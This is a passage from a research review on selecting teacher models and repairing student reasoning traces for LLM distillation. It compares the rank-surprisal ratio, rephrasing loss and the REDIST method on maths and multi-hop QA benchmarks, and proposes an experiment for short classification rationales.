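The rank-surprisal ratio requires complete solutions from every candidate teacher. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, choose a teacher without any:

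1. Ask each teacher to explain in its own words what a sample of problems is asking.
2. Run the untrained student over the first 100 tokens of each explanation and average its loss.
3. Use the teacher with the lowest average.

This loss is average surprisal, so the method picks the most familiar wording. The same rule worked poorly on whole solutions. Jin and colleagues argue that familiarity is useful in a restatement because it lets the student concentrate on learning the solution. The unfamiliar steps in a solution, however, may be the ones worth learning.

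One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on six teachers' solutions to 1,000 problems. QwQ-32B had the lowest rephrasing loss and produced the most accurate student, at 43.6%. Students trained on the other teachers' solutions scored 37.3% (Phi-4), 34.4% and 24.9% (two Gemma 4 models), 14.7% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 14.5% (GPT-OSS-120B). Accuracy fell as the rephrasing loss rose. The loss on the opening tokens of ordinary solutions didn't predict accuracy, partly because some teachers start solving without restating the problem.

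Jin and colleagues tested only six teachers and one student, and they don't compare their score with the rank-surprisal ratio. The method's main attraction is that it needs few generated tokens, at most 150,000 per teacher for 1,000 questions, while 200 complete traces of the usual length come to about 1.8 million. The 53-fold speedup the paper reports is for its whole method of building a dataset, including the choice of problems.

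The three studies disagree about some teachers, even when the student is a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Phi-4 ranked last of 11 teachers in Yang and colleagues' study, second of six in Jin and colleagues' and among the best in Yu and colleagues'. GPT-OSS-120B was near the bottom in the first two and near the top in the third, while QwQ-32B did well in all three. The studies differ in the amount of training text, the limits on its length and the scoring, and any of these could change the ranking.

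### Repairing the student's own reasoning

Researchers can start from the student's own text instead of searching for a teacher whose text suits the student. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) gives some reason to try this. It compared four sets of mathematics solutions and found that the higher a reward model rated a set for quality, the less useful the set was for training. The small model's own filtered solutions had the lowest rating (1.47) and gave the best accuracy (37.1%), while the highest-rated set (1.88) gave 30.0%.

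A student's own text can't supply knowledge that the student lacks, however. REDIST, the method that Li, Shi and colleagues tested on questions with supporting passages, has a second model correct the student's drafts:

1. The student writes four drafts for each training question.
2. A frozen copy of the student reads each draft and assigns a probability to the gold answer. The draft with the highest probability is the starting point, with preference for drafts that reached the right answer.
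3. The second model, usually Qwen3-14B, writes four new versions. If the draft's answer was right, it revises the reasoning against the passages. If the answer was wrong, it also receives the gold answer and repairs the reasoning.
4. The frozen copy reads the original and the new versions. From those that lead it to the gold answer, the program keeps the one that gives that answer the highest probability.
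5. The student trains on the chosen trace and the gold answer, with a little extra weight on the answer.

Qwen3-8B trained with REDIST on MuSiQue scored 58.4% on that dataset and 68.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it hadn't trained on. Training on labels alone gave scores 2.2 points lower on MuSiQue and 20.7 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With 1,000 test questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so REDIST's advantage is clear only on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

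The second model doesn't need to be stronger than the student. With Qwen3-4B as the second model, the 8-billion-parameter student still scored 58.1% and 64.8%. When Qwen3-14B revised correct drafts, it changed only about 1% of the tokens, compared with 30% for repairs.

For 4,000 questions, REDIST needs 16,000 drafts, up to 16,000 rewrites and a reading pass for each before training begins. Li, Shi and colleagues report no running times, but the traces are short and the trained student runs on its own.

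Like simulatability, the last selection step is vulnerable to label leakage. REDIST discards traces that explicitly declare an answer, but the remaining traces can still contain it. For example, a chain of facts about a film's director will usually end by naming the director.

### Do these scores work for short rationales?

REDIST's experiments also include the best available test of the rank-surprisal ratio outside mathematics. Li, Shi and colleagues had one teacher answer each question under six prompts for different styles of reasoning, then used various scores to select one trace per question. Each column gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the dataset it trained on.

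| Training text | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 56.2 | 69.8 |
| Lowest surprisal | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 56.8 | 62.9 |
| LARK | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 72.7 |

The ratio was better than plain surprisal on one dataset and worse on the other. Across four students and both datasets, it was better in only three of eight cases. This was a hard test because all the candidates came from a single teacher, and Yang and colleagues found that the ratio distinguishes between teachers more than between traces by the same teacher. REDIST also trained on more of the questions than the three selection methods did, so its lead over them isn't due to better traces alone.

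Nobody has tested these scores on short rationales for text classification, and there are several reasons to expect them to work less well there. The first is that the scores would be noisier, because the ratio is computed from averages over tokens. The rationales in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments have about 36 tokens each, while the traces selected for Qwen-2.5-7B had almost 10,000. If tokens were independent, the averages for one short rationale would be about 16 times as noisy. Averaging over thousands of rationales would remove most of that noise, so the scores are more likely to work for choosing a teacher than for choosing individual rationales.

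The ratio also doesn't account for the label, so a fluent argument for the wrong class could score well. Wrong answers did little harm in Yang and colleagues' data, perhaps because a long solution contains many useful steps before its mistake. But Xu and colleagues' student models got worse when trained on rationales that didn't match their labels. In classification, a check against the gold label should probably come before the ratio.

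The scores may also measure the wrong thing for students that write the label before the rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues found that such students learned almost as much from rationales whose words had been shuffled as from intact ones, even though shuffling would make a rationale much harder for the student to predict and so greatly change its score.

A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. Ten frozen teachers would write rationales, without seeing the labels, for three tasks such as topic classification, natural language inference and CommonsenseQA. The researchers would keep only questions that every teacher answered correctly, so that all the training sets had the same questions and labels. They would then compute the rank-surprisal ratio, average surprisal and rephrasing loss for two student models from different families, with the cutoff set to 100 in advance.

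Next, they would train each student on each teacher's rationales, both explain-first and label-first, with three random seeds. That makes 360 short training runs, plus 18 with labels alone to show whether the rationales help. A useful score would rank the teachers in roughly the same order as the students' gains. To test whether the match between rationale and student matters, they would swap the two students' scores. If one student's scores predicted the other's gains just as well, the scores would be measuring how good a teacher is for small models in general.
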